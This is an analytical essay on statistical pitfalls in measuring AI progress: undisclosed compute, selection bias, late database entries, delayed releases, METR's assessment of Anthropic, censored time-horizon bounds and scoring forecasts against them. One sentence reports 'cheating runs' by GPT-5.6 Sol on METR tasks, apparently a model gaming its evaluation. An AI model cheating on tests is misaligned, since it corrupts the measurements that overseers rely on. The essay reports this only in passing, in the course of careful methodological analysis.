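IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing the compute figure has a competitive disadvantage and said that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for that reason. OpenAI weighed a similar disadvantage before publishing its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Laboratories therefore know the value when they decide whether to disclose it.

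Anthropic also had a reason to disclose this value. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the compute threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, and McCandlish argued that the higher threshold could miss capable models. A low figure supports that argument and suggests that Anthropic trains efficiently. If most of its models had used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the company would have had less reason to disclose it.

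The bound itself should cause little bias. Regulators were already using the 10²⁶ threshold, so Anthropic didn't pick it to sit just above its own values, and the factor above is reasonable once the statement exists. Models with no disclosure at all are the bigger problem. If developers talk more readily about small training runs, the undisclosed runs are larger on average than the disclosed ones. They could also be smaller, since a company raising money may want to advertise a large run and keep quiet about a small one.

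### Imputation, selection models and worst-case limits

Suppose developers release ten models in a year and disclose the compute of six. The base-10 logarithms of those six values average 25.0. An analyst who wants the same average for all ten models can handle the four missing values in three ways.

*Imputation* predicts each missing value from other data, such as price, parameter count or benchmark scores. If the prediction for the four models averages 25.6, the average for all ten is 25.24, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The analyst should draw each missing value at random from a distribution around its prediction, repeat the analysis many times and include the spread of the results in the final uncertainty. Otherwise the imputed values look as certain as the disclosed ones.

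Imputation fails when the relation it uses doesn't hold for the missing models. Nesov's guess for Opus 4 came partly from Anthropic's cost of serving the model. When the new bound suggested a value perhaps four times lower, he could still match the costs by changing his assumptions about number format, chip utilisation and the amount of training text. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and later spending estimates, and say that converting dollars to operations involved guesswork about chips, utilisation and prices.

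Imputation can also be circular. Whitfill and colleagues argue that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. An analyst who uses that relationship to estimate missing compute from time horizons can't then use the completed dataset to test it.

Pretraining loss is a poor basis for imputing capability, because later training can raise capability without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In that comparison, GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149).

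*A selection model* describes the compute and the decision to disclose it together. James Heckman developed the approach in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. In its simplest form,

log₁₀ C = a + ε

and the developer discloses C if c + u is positive. Here ε has standard deviation σ, u is a standard normal variable, and ρ is the correlation between them. A negative ρ means that larger runs are less likely to be disclosed. The disclosed logarithms then average

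a + ρσ φ(c)/Φ(c)

With 60% of models disclosed, φ(c)/Φ(c) is 0.64. If σ is 0.5 and ρ is −0.5, the disclosed average is 0.16 too low, so a is 25.16.

The weakness is ρ, which the analyst can estimate only by assuming a normal distribution or by finding a variable that affects disclosure but has no connection with compute. A legal duty to report is usually unsuitable because it tends to start at a compute threshold. A stock-market listing might work if it makes a company disclose more about all its models, whatever their size. Without such a variable, trying several values of ρ and reporting all the results is more honest than relying on the normal distribution.

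*Worst-case limits*, which Charles Manski developed from the late 1980s, set the missing values to their lowest and then their highest possible values. For an average, this requires assuming a range for those values, such as 10²³ to 10²⁷ operations for each run in the group.

| Treatment of the four blanks | Typical compute of all ten |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Imputed at 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
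| Selection model, ρ = −0.5 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Selection model, ρ = −0.9 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Selection model, ρ = +0.5 | 0.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Worst-case limits | 0.16 × 10²⁵ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |

The limits span a factor of 40, but a partial disclosure narrows them without further assumptions. If the developer of the four models says that all used under 10²⁶ operations, the upper limit falls to 2.5 × 10²⁵. If it says only that "most" did, at least three must be below 10²⁶, and the upper limit is 3.2 × 10²⁵.

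Limits on the share of models above a threshold require no assumption about the size of the missing values, but they can be very wide. Suppose 10% of the 1,429 compute values in Epoch AI's database exceed the threshold. The share among all 3,731 models is then between 4% and 66%. There are no such limits for the median, because more than half of the values are missing.

For Epoch AI's database as a whole, worst-case limits are therefore close to useless, and some form of imputation is unavoidable. The limits work better for a small group with few missing values, such as one year's leading models, where they show whether a conclusion depends on values the developers haven't disclosed. That check matters more than precision in the imputed values.

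### Models that enter the database late

Epoch AI automatically searches for new models every week. It says major models should appear within two weeks of release, while others are added later, during periodic literature reviews. Counts for recent months are therefore too low, and a chart of releases per quarter tends to show a drop at the end that later disappears.

An analyst can correct for this with dated copies of the database. Suppose an earlier quarter had 18 models after three months, 24 after six months and 30 in the end. Three months after a quarter, then, 60% of its models are normally listed. If the latest quarter has 12 models at the same age, the estimate for the full quarter is

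12 / 0.6 = 20

The standard error is √(12 × 0.4)/0.6, or 3.7 models, even if the 60% is exactly right. Epidemiologists use the same correction for cases of disease that doctors report late. The 60% has to come from quarters old enough to be nearly complete, because in newer quarters only models with short delays have been entered. Catch-up lags have the same problem.

Late entry also distorts averages, because the largest models are listed first. Suppose the 20 models consist of 4 major ones that used 10²⁶ operations each and 16 minor ones that used 10²⁴ each. After three months, the database has all 4 major models but only 8 of the minor ones. The base-10 logarithm of compute averages 24.67 for the 12 listed models and 24.4 for all 20, so the listed models overstate typical compute by a factor of 1.8. Counting each listed minor model twice removes the bias.

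Imprecise dates cause a smaller problem. When Epoch AI knows only the year a model was published, it enters 1 July as the date, which puts all such models in the third quarter. Anyone counting models by quarter should leave them out or spread them over the year.

### The public frontier as a lower bound

No correction based on past listings can recover models that developers never announce. On any date, the best released model shows only that the actual frontier is at least that high. If developers hold every model for d months before release, the public frontier today is the actual frontier of d months ago:

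log₂ H(public) = a + b(t − d)

A constant delay d lowers the line by bd doublings but does not change its slope b. With a doubling time of 4 months and a delay of 2 months, the public frontier is half a doubling too low.

A changing delay does alter the slope. Suppose the delay grows from 2 to 5 months over a year. The public then sees only 9 months of progress in 12 months, or 9/4 = 2.25 doublings, and the observed doubling time is 12/2.25 = 5.3 months. In general, if the delay grows by g months per month, the observed doubling time is

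D / (1 − g)

where D is the true one. If the delay shrinks from 5 months to 2 instead, g is −0.25 and progress appears to speed up to one doubling every 3.2 months.

Delays have been long enough for this to matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes longer holds for safety testing as a likely direction for US regulation, and discusses a hold of six extra months. If developers phased in those six months over one year, a true doubling time of 4 months would appear to be 8 months.

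If the analyst knew when each model finished training, using those dates in place of release dates would solve the problem. But the dates come from the developers, and outsiders can rarely check them. The analyst must also date every model the same way. The seven-model example has a doubling time of 4 months. If developers had held each model for three months before release, and the analyst replaced the last one with an unreleased model that finished training on the last one's release date, the new point would be 0.75 doublings above the public line. The estimated doubling time would fall to 3.7 months, even though progress had not accelerated.

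### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a rare case in which outsiders could add unreleased models to the record. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists an older unreleased model from 2022 in the assessment and three recent ones that finished training in July, August–September and September–October.

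With these models included, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The previous estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to the new unreleased models.

The difference is small compared with the uncertainty. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A ratio of 1.7 would mean 26 points a year, which is within the range of 23 to 43 that METR's interval implies. Released models alone also show a change. In a comment on the METR report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that Anthropic's growth roughly doubled in late 2025 on Epoch AI's ordinary index, which uses no internal models.

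The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the change. Because of them, thezvi rejects a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump combined with growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. A formal test for a change of slope is needed to choose between these readings, and the internal models add less to such a test than you would expect from how many there are. Two of the internal data points share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same pretrained models.

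METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, a wider range than the statistical interval. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is another reason not to estimate Anthropic's undisclosed compute from its models' scores.

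Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A month later, Kaplan's charts also included three unreleased models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) dates them to August, September and November 2026 and notes that the last scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Some or all of them may be the models that METR saw, dated differently, so an analyst who enters both sets as six separate models may count some of them twice. If the analyst adds them to an industry-wide frontier without other developers' internal models, Anthropic will seem further ahead than it is, and the industry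 trend will turn upward where the internal data begin.

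## Testing for acceleration and checking bounds against harder tasks

Bounds cause the most trouble when we test whether AI progress is speeding up. One or two bounds needn't change a trend line through many models much, because the older models determine most of its slope. But a recent change in slope affects only the newest models, which are the ones with bounds instead of exact measurements.

### A change of slope in the seven-model example

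In the seven-model example, horizons doubled every 4 months and the test had a ceiling of 8 hours, so the models from months 20 and 24 both have records of "at least 8 hours". To test whether the pace changed after month 16, an analyst adds a term to the trend:

μ = a + bx + c × max(0, x − 16)

Here c is the change in slope, and c = 0 means steady growth. The exact records end at month 16, so only the two bounds carry information about c. The table gives the log-likelihood of the bounds, again assuming a scatter of 0.5 doublings.

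| Growth after month 16 | Predicted horizons | Log-likelihood of the two bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 8 and 8 hours | −1.39 |
| Continues | 16 and 32 hours | −0.02 |
| Doubles in speed | 32 and 128 hours | about 0 |

The bounds are about four times as probable if growth continued as if it stopped. This is evidence against a halt, but it falls short of 95% confidence, which needs a log-likelihood difference of 1.92, or a ratio of about seven. The bounds barely distinguish steady growth from growth at twice the speed. A third record of "at least 8 hours" would rule out a halt at exactly 8 hours but not one at 16 hours, and it would add no evidence about acceleration.

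If a harder test measured the last two models at 32 and 128 hours, the log-likelihood would be 10 higher under doubled speed than under steady growth. Bounds can also reveal acceleration if they lie well above the old trend line. With a ceiling of 32 hours and both models recorded as "at least 32 hours", the log-likelihood would be 3.8 higher under doubled speed.

The 16-hour lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't show acceleration, because the line through METR's other eleven record-setting models since 2024 predicts about 18 hours. The next table shows fits of the same kind of bent line to all twelve models, with a possible bend in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. Each fit treats the value for Mythos as exact, using either 16 hours or one end of METR's interval.

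| Mythos entered as | Doubling time before the bend | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 97 days | about 450 days |
| 16 hours | 98 days | 114 days |
| 55 hours | 101 days | 46 days |

With a single straight line, the same three entries gave doubling times between 90 and 105 days. Here the estimates range from a near halt to more than twice the earlier speed. If the analyst treats the models' scatter of 0.27 doublings as the only error, both extremes pass an ordinary significance test, one as a slowdown and the other as an acceleration.

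Claude Opus 4.6, the last model with a point estimate, gives little sign of a change. A line through the ten earlier record-setters predicts 11.9 hours for it, close to its estimate of 12 hours. The prediction falls to 10.4 hours if METR's later correction lowers GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a sixth, as it did Opus 4.6. The estimate can look like a jump because, as Lee notes, it is about twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 is far above METR's seven-month doubling trend since 2019 and roughly on the faster trend since 2024.

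The 80% horizon avoids some of the problem because it is further from the ceiling. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos at 4 hours on METR's 80% chart. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies 71 minutes, so the 80% horizon grew by nearly 1.8 doublings in two months, compared with the 0.6 expected from a 99-day doubling time. Some of that growth is probably an artefact of Opus 4.6's unusually flat curve. If Opus 4.6 is given METR's shared slope, the rise is 1.3 doublings. This is the best evidence in METR's data for a jump at Mythos, but it compares only two models. Marcus also cites an earlier chart by Naam that shows Mythos not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

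### Ranking models above the ceiling

A frontier series contains only models that beat every earlier model. If two models have horizons of "at least 16 hours", we can't tell whether the later one set a record. A rule that requires a strictly higher value will leave this newest model out of the series.

The analyst could estimate the chance that the later model is better. In the seven-model example, the model from month 24 has a 92% chance of being better than the one from month 20 if the trend continued, and a 50% chance if growth stopped. The ranking therefore depends on whether the trend continued, which is what the analyst is trying to test. GPT-5.6 Sol is a worse case in METR's record. Its horizon is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the cheating runs, so it could be below Mythos or far above it.

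Choosing the models by a rule that doesn't depend on their scores is safer. One such rule is to include the main numbered releases of a few leading developers and exclude minor variants. The trend then describes those developers' flagship models instead of the strict frontier, but a model stays in the dataset whatever its score. Carrying the record forward day by day is riskier. If an analyst enters a bound of 16 hours as exact and carries it forward for 200 days, the trend is fitted to 200 days of data that show no progress.

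### Epoch AI's tests on four metrics

The most systematic search for a change of pace is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, before METR listed Mythos. It covers four metrics:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

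Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. They included a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that bend upward, one of which reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average prediction error over the following six months. It also tried four ways of selecting models, including the rule about numbered releases above, and its broad conclusions held under all four.

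Three of the four metrics had accelerated relative to a straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted these three best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Because the split is by type of model, it has no single break date, but Epoch AI links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth metric, WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, and adds that the test might miss a real change because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

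METR's series was the most exposed to a ceiling. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. The mathematics index and the Epoch Capabilities Index had more room, since they include FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI didn't declare saturated until September. Epoch AI rescaled WeirdML V2 scores to allow for questions on which the best possible result is below 100%.

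None of this undermines the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. METR's horizons were then under an hour, far below the ceiling, and artificially low scores at the end of a series would have made an acceleration harder to find. The study provides much less evidence about a second acceleration in 2026. Several of the upward-bending curves fitted about as well as the split, and they differ most for the newest models. Outsiders need other evidence about those models, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal models.

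Anyone repeating the study with later data would have to change its scoring, because Epoch AI used unweighted least squares and average prediction errors, which both need exact values. Suppose an analyst applies that method to the seven-model example, fits curves up to month 16, and enters the last two bounds as exactly 8 hours. A curve that stops growing has an error of zero, the correct curve has an error of 1.6 doublings, and a curve whose growth rate doubles has an error of 3.2, so the method wrongly favors the curve that stops growing. The analyst can fix this by scoring each curve by the log of the probability it gives to each bound, which produces the three values in the first table, and by using the log density for exact records.

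Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that any claim about the size or speed of progress needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. A trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. In Nguyen and Fithian's re-estimated horizons, for example, steady growth in ability would look like a slowdown once models pass 30 minutes, because tasks just below that length differ little in difficulty. I think the objection is right about unqualified claims of "acceleration", but it doesn't rule out narrower claims, such as that METR's horizon doubled faster after 2024 than before. Agreement among several metrics helps somewhat, but Epoch AI's three accelerating metrics all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated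 their training.

### What the January 2026 suite changed

The direct way to check a bound is to test the model on harder tasks. METR has changed its task suite twice, and enlarging it in January 2026 cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. METR also published doubling times for both suites.

| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
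| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and used their old values in both.

METR's comparison lists seven models from 2023 onward with horizons from both the old and new task suites. A line through those seven gives a doubling time of 172 days with the old values and 137 with the new ones, so the change doesn't come from using a different set of models. Nearly three quarters of the change in slope comes from two versions of GPT-4, which are nowhere near the old suite's ceiling and whose horizons fell by 35% and 57%. If the ceiling had hidden some of the growth, the strongest model should have gained most from the longer tasks, but GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and o3's by 29%, against 11% for the stronger Opus 4.5. METR's explanation is that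 the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Most of the difference between METR's new figures and its familiar doubling time of seven months comes from the starting year. *METR Time Horizons* reported that METR's estimates of AI progress had become much faster, with a headline rate of ten times a year. That rate corresponds to a doubling time of 110 days, but the old suite had already given 109 days for models since 2024.

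The mix of tasks could matter even more in future suites. In a note on the limits of the method, METR reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, or five to seven doublings. An analyst who combines time horizons from two suites should first rerun several older models on the new suite and check that their horizons match the earlier estimates.

### The November 2026 tasks and a retest of Mythos

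METR's second change, in November 2026, introduced tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America reports that progress on automatically checkable tasks still follows an exponential trend. Kinniment and colleagues publish time-horizon diagnostics and robustness checks with the results, and an analyst should consult these before using any new value near the top of the range.

Retesting Mythos on these tasks would be the most useful single check, and an analyst can set the criterion in advance. The line through the other eleven models gives a 95% prediction range of about 11 to 30 hours for a model released in April 2026. A result of 20 hours would fit the old trend, while a result above 30 would be evidence that Mythos was ahead of it. A lower bound of 40 hours would also be enough. Both of the earlier index-based predictions, 40 and 87 hours, are above the range.

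The retest would also have to include older models. GPT-5's 55% rise in January was 0.6 doublings, nearly the distance from the middle of the prediction range to its edge. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also rise by half a doubling on the new tasks, then half a doubling of Mythos's rise is due to the change in tasks.

Longer tasks may also not be harder in the way the scale assumes. Cotra argues that many projects lasting months are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, much as a school test with 100 questions is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might also do much longer ones, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without much gain in ability. She expects splitting projects up this way to work only partly, because dividing a long project well is itself a long task.

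The update also includes tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations for METR. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These grades are interval-censored, since each covers a range of quality. They show improvement over the year, but calculating a rate from them would require knowing how wide each range is.

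OpenAI's internal research tasks are also useful here because their success rates, between 13% and 46%, are far from any ceiling. If we place the two length bands at their midpoints and fit the type of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. Two dates give only one growth rate, so we can't yet use these results to test for acceleration.

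Naam uses the same company's data to argue that benchmark-based horizons are badly misleading. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success at 16 minutes, a thirty-third of what an extrapolation from capability indices suggests. The difference in horizon length is hard to interpret because OpenAI's tasks and the people who set their expected times differ from METR's. He also finds that the internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October. This is the more serious challenge, because a constant difference in task times would not affect growth rates.

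### Checks before trusting a result

The first check is to simulate data with a known slope. The analyst keeps the real release dates, scatter and ceiling, generates horizons around a line with that slope, turns every value above the ceiling into a bound, and fits the trend. Over a few thousand repetitions, the average fitted slope should be close to the true one, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true slope, and a test for a change of slope should wrongly find one about 5% of the time. If the analyst chose the break date in the real data by looking for the best fit, each repetition must include the same search, or the simulation will understate the false-positive rate.

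A second round of simulations, with a real change of slope built in, shows how often the test would detect the change. For METR's twelve models and a change in December 2025, a normal approximation can replace the simulations. It assumes a known scatter of 0.27 doublings. The middle column leaves out Mythos because the 16-hour bound adds almost no information here.

| Speed after December 2025 | Chance of detection, Mythos as a bound | Chance of detection, Mythos measured |
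|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the earlier rate | 16% | 46% |
| 2 times | 48% | 96% |
| 3 times | 97% | nearly 100% |

A test that found no acceleration in the public METR series would be poor evidence against a 1.5-fold speed-up and only modest evidence against a twofold one. One more exact value would make the test much more informative.

Varying the bound and leaving out one model at a time show which conclusions depend on a single record. With Mythos at 16 hours, removing any one of the twelve models leaves the straight-line doubling time between 98 and 102 days. The estimate of recent acceleration is not this stable, as the table with the bend in December 2025 shows. Epoch AI checked its ranking of curves in a similar way, dropping each observation in turn and treating any curve that overtook the best one in at least 5% of the reruns as a serious alternative.

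The earlier test with an artificial ceiling can also check how a method handles changes in slope. If the ceiling is set at 4 hours and bounds are treated as exact values, progress in METR's series appears to stop soon after GPT-5 in August 2025, although the measured frontier more than tripled by February 2026. Any method that reports a slowdown in this test will also report one at the real ceiling.

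This check works best with the individual task results. The analyst deletes every task longer than 4 hours, recomputes each model's lower limit, and counts how many of the known horizons lie above their limits. With 95% lower limits, about 19 in 20 horizons should lie above them, though models that attempt the same tasks tend to fail the check together. Capping task lengths at eight hours, as METR's March note did, can't replace this check because it keeps the results on long tasks and changes only their recorded lengths.

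### Scoring a forecast against a bound

When an outcome is known only as a lower bound, a forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to exceeding that bound. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year is approximately normal on the base-2 log scale, with a median of 24 hours and a standard deviation of 0.84. It gives a 76% chance of exceeding 16 hours, for a score of ln 0.757 ≈ −0.28. Because the longest horizon to date can't fall, a lower bound from the spring also applies to the end of the year, though a later result could raise it.

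In March, Cotra changed her guess to over 100 hours. The table compares her January forecast with two others that have the same spread, one with a median of 100 hours and one with a median of 12. The last column shows each forecast's log density at 40 hours, which would be its score if a harder test later put the year-end frontier at exactly that length. Higher scores are better.

| Median forecast | Chance of exceeding 16 hours | Score for "at least 16 hours" | Score for exactly 40 hours |
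|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 31% | −1.17 | −2.88 |
| 24 hours | 76% | −0.28 | −1.13 |
| 100 hours | 99.9% | −0.00 | −1.98 |

The highest forecast always scores best against the lower bound, and a median of 10,000 hours would score even better. If the exact value turned out to be 40 hours, January's forecast would rank first. A contest scored only on bounds therefore rewards exaggeration, and its organisers should withhold the final ranking until some outcomes have exact values. The scores in the two right-hand columns are on different scales, so forecasters can be compared only if they are all scored on the same records.

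The choice of bound matters too. If the organisers use 8.5 hours, the lower end of METR's interval for Mythos, they learn almost nothing, because the January forecast gave a 96% chance of a horizon at least that long and so scores −0.04. They should also say beforehand whether the question concerns the true horizon or METR's published estimate, and how they will resolve it if METR publishes only a bound. Cotra anticipated that problem in March, when she doubted that her colleagues could build tasks able to measure the best models through the end of the year.

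To judge calibration over many forecasts, an analyst finds the percentile where each outcome fell in its forecast. If the forecasts are well calibrated, those percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A lower bound of 16 hours puts the outcome at or above the 24th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, so the percentile is also right-censored. A Kaplan–Meier curve can combine it with the exact percentiles from other forecasts.
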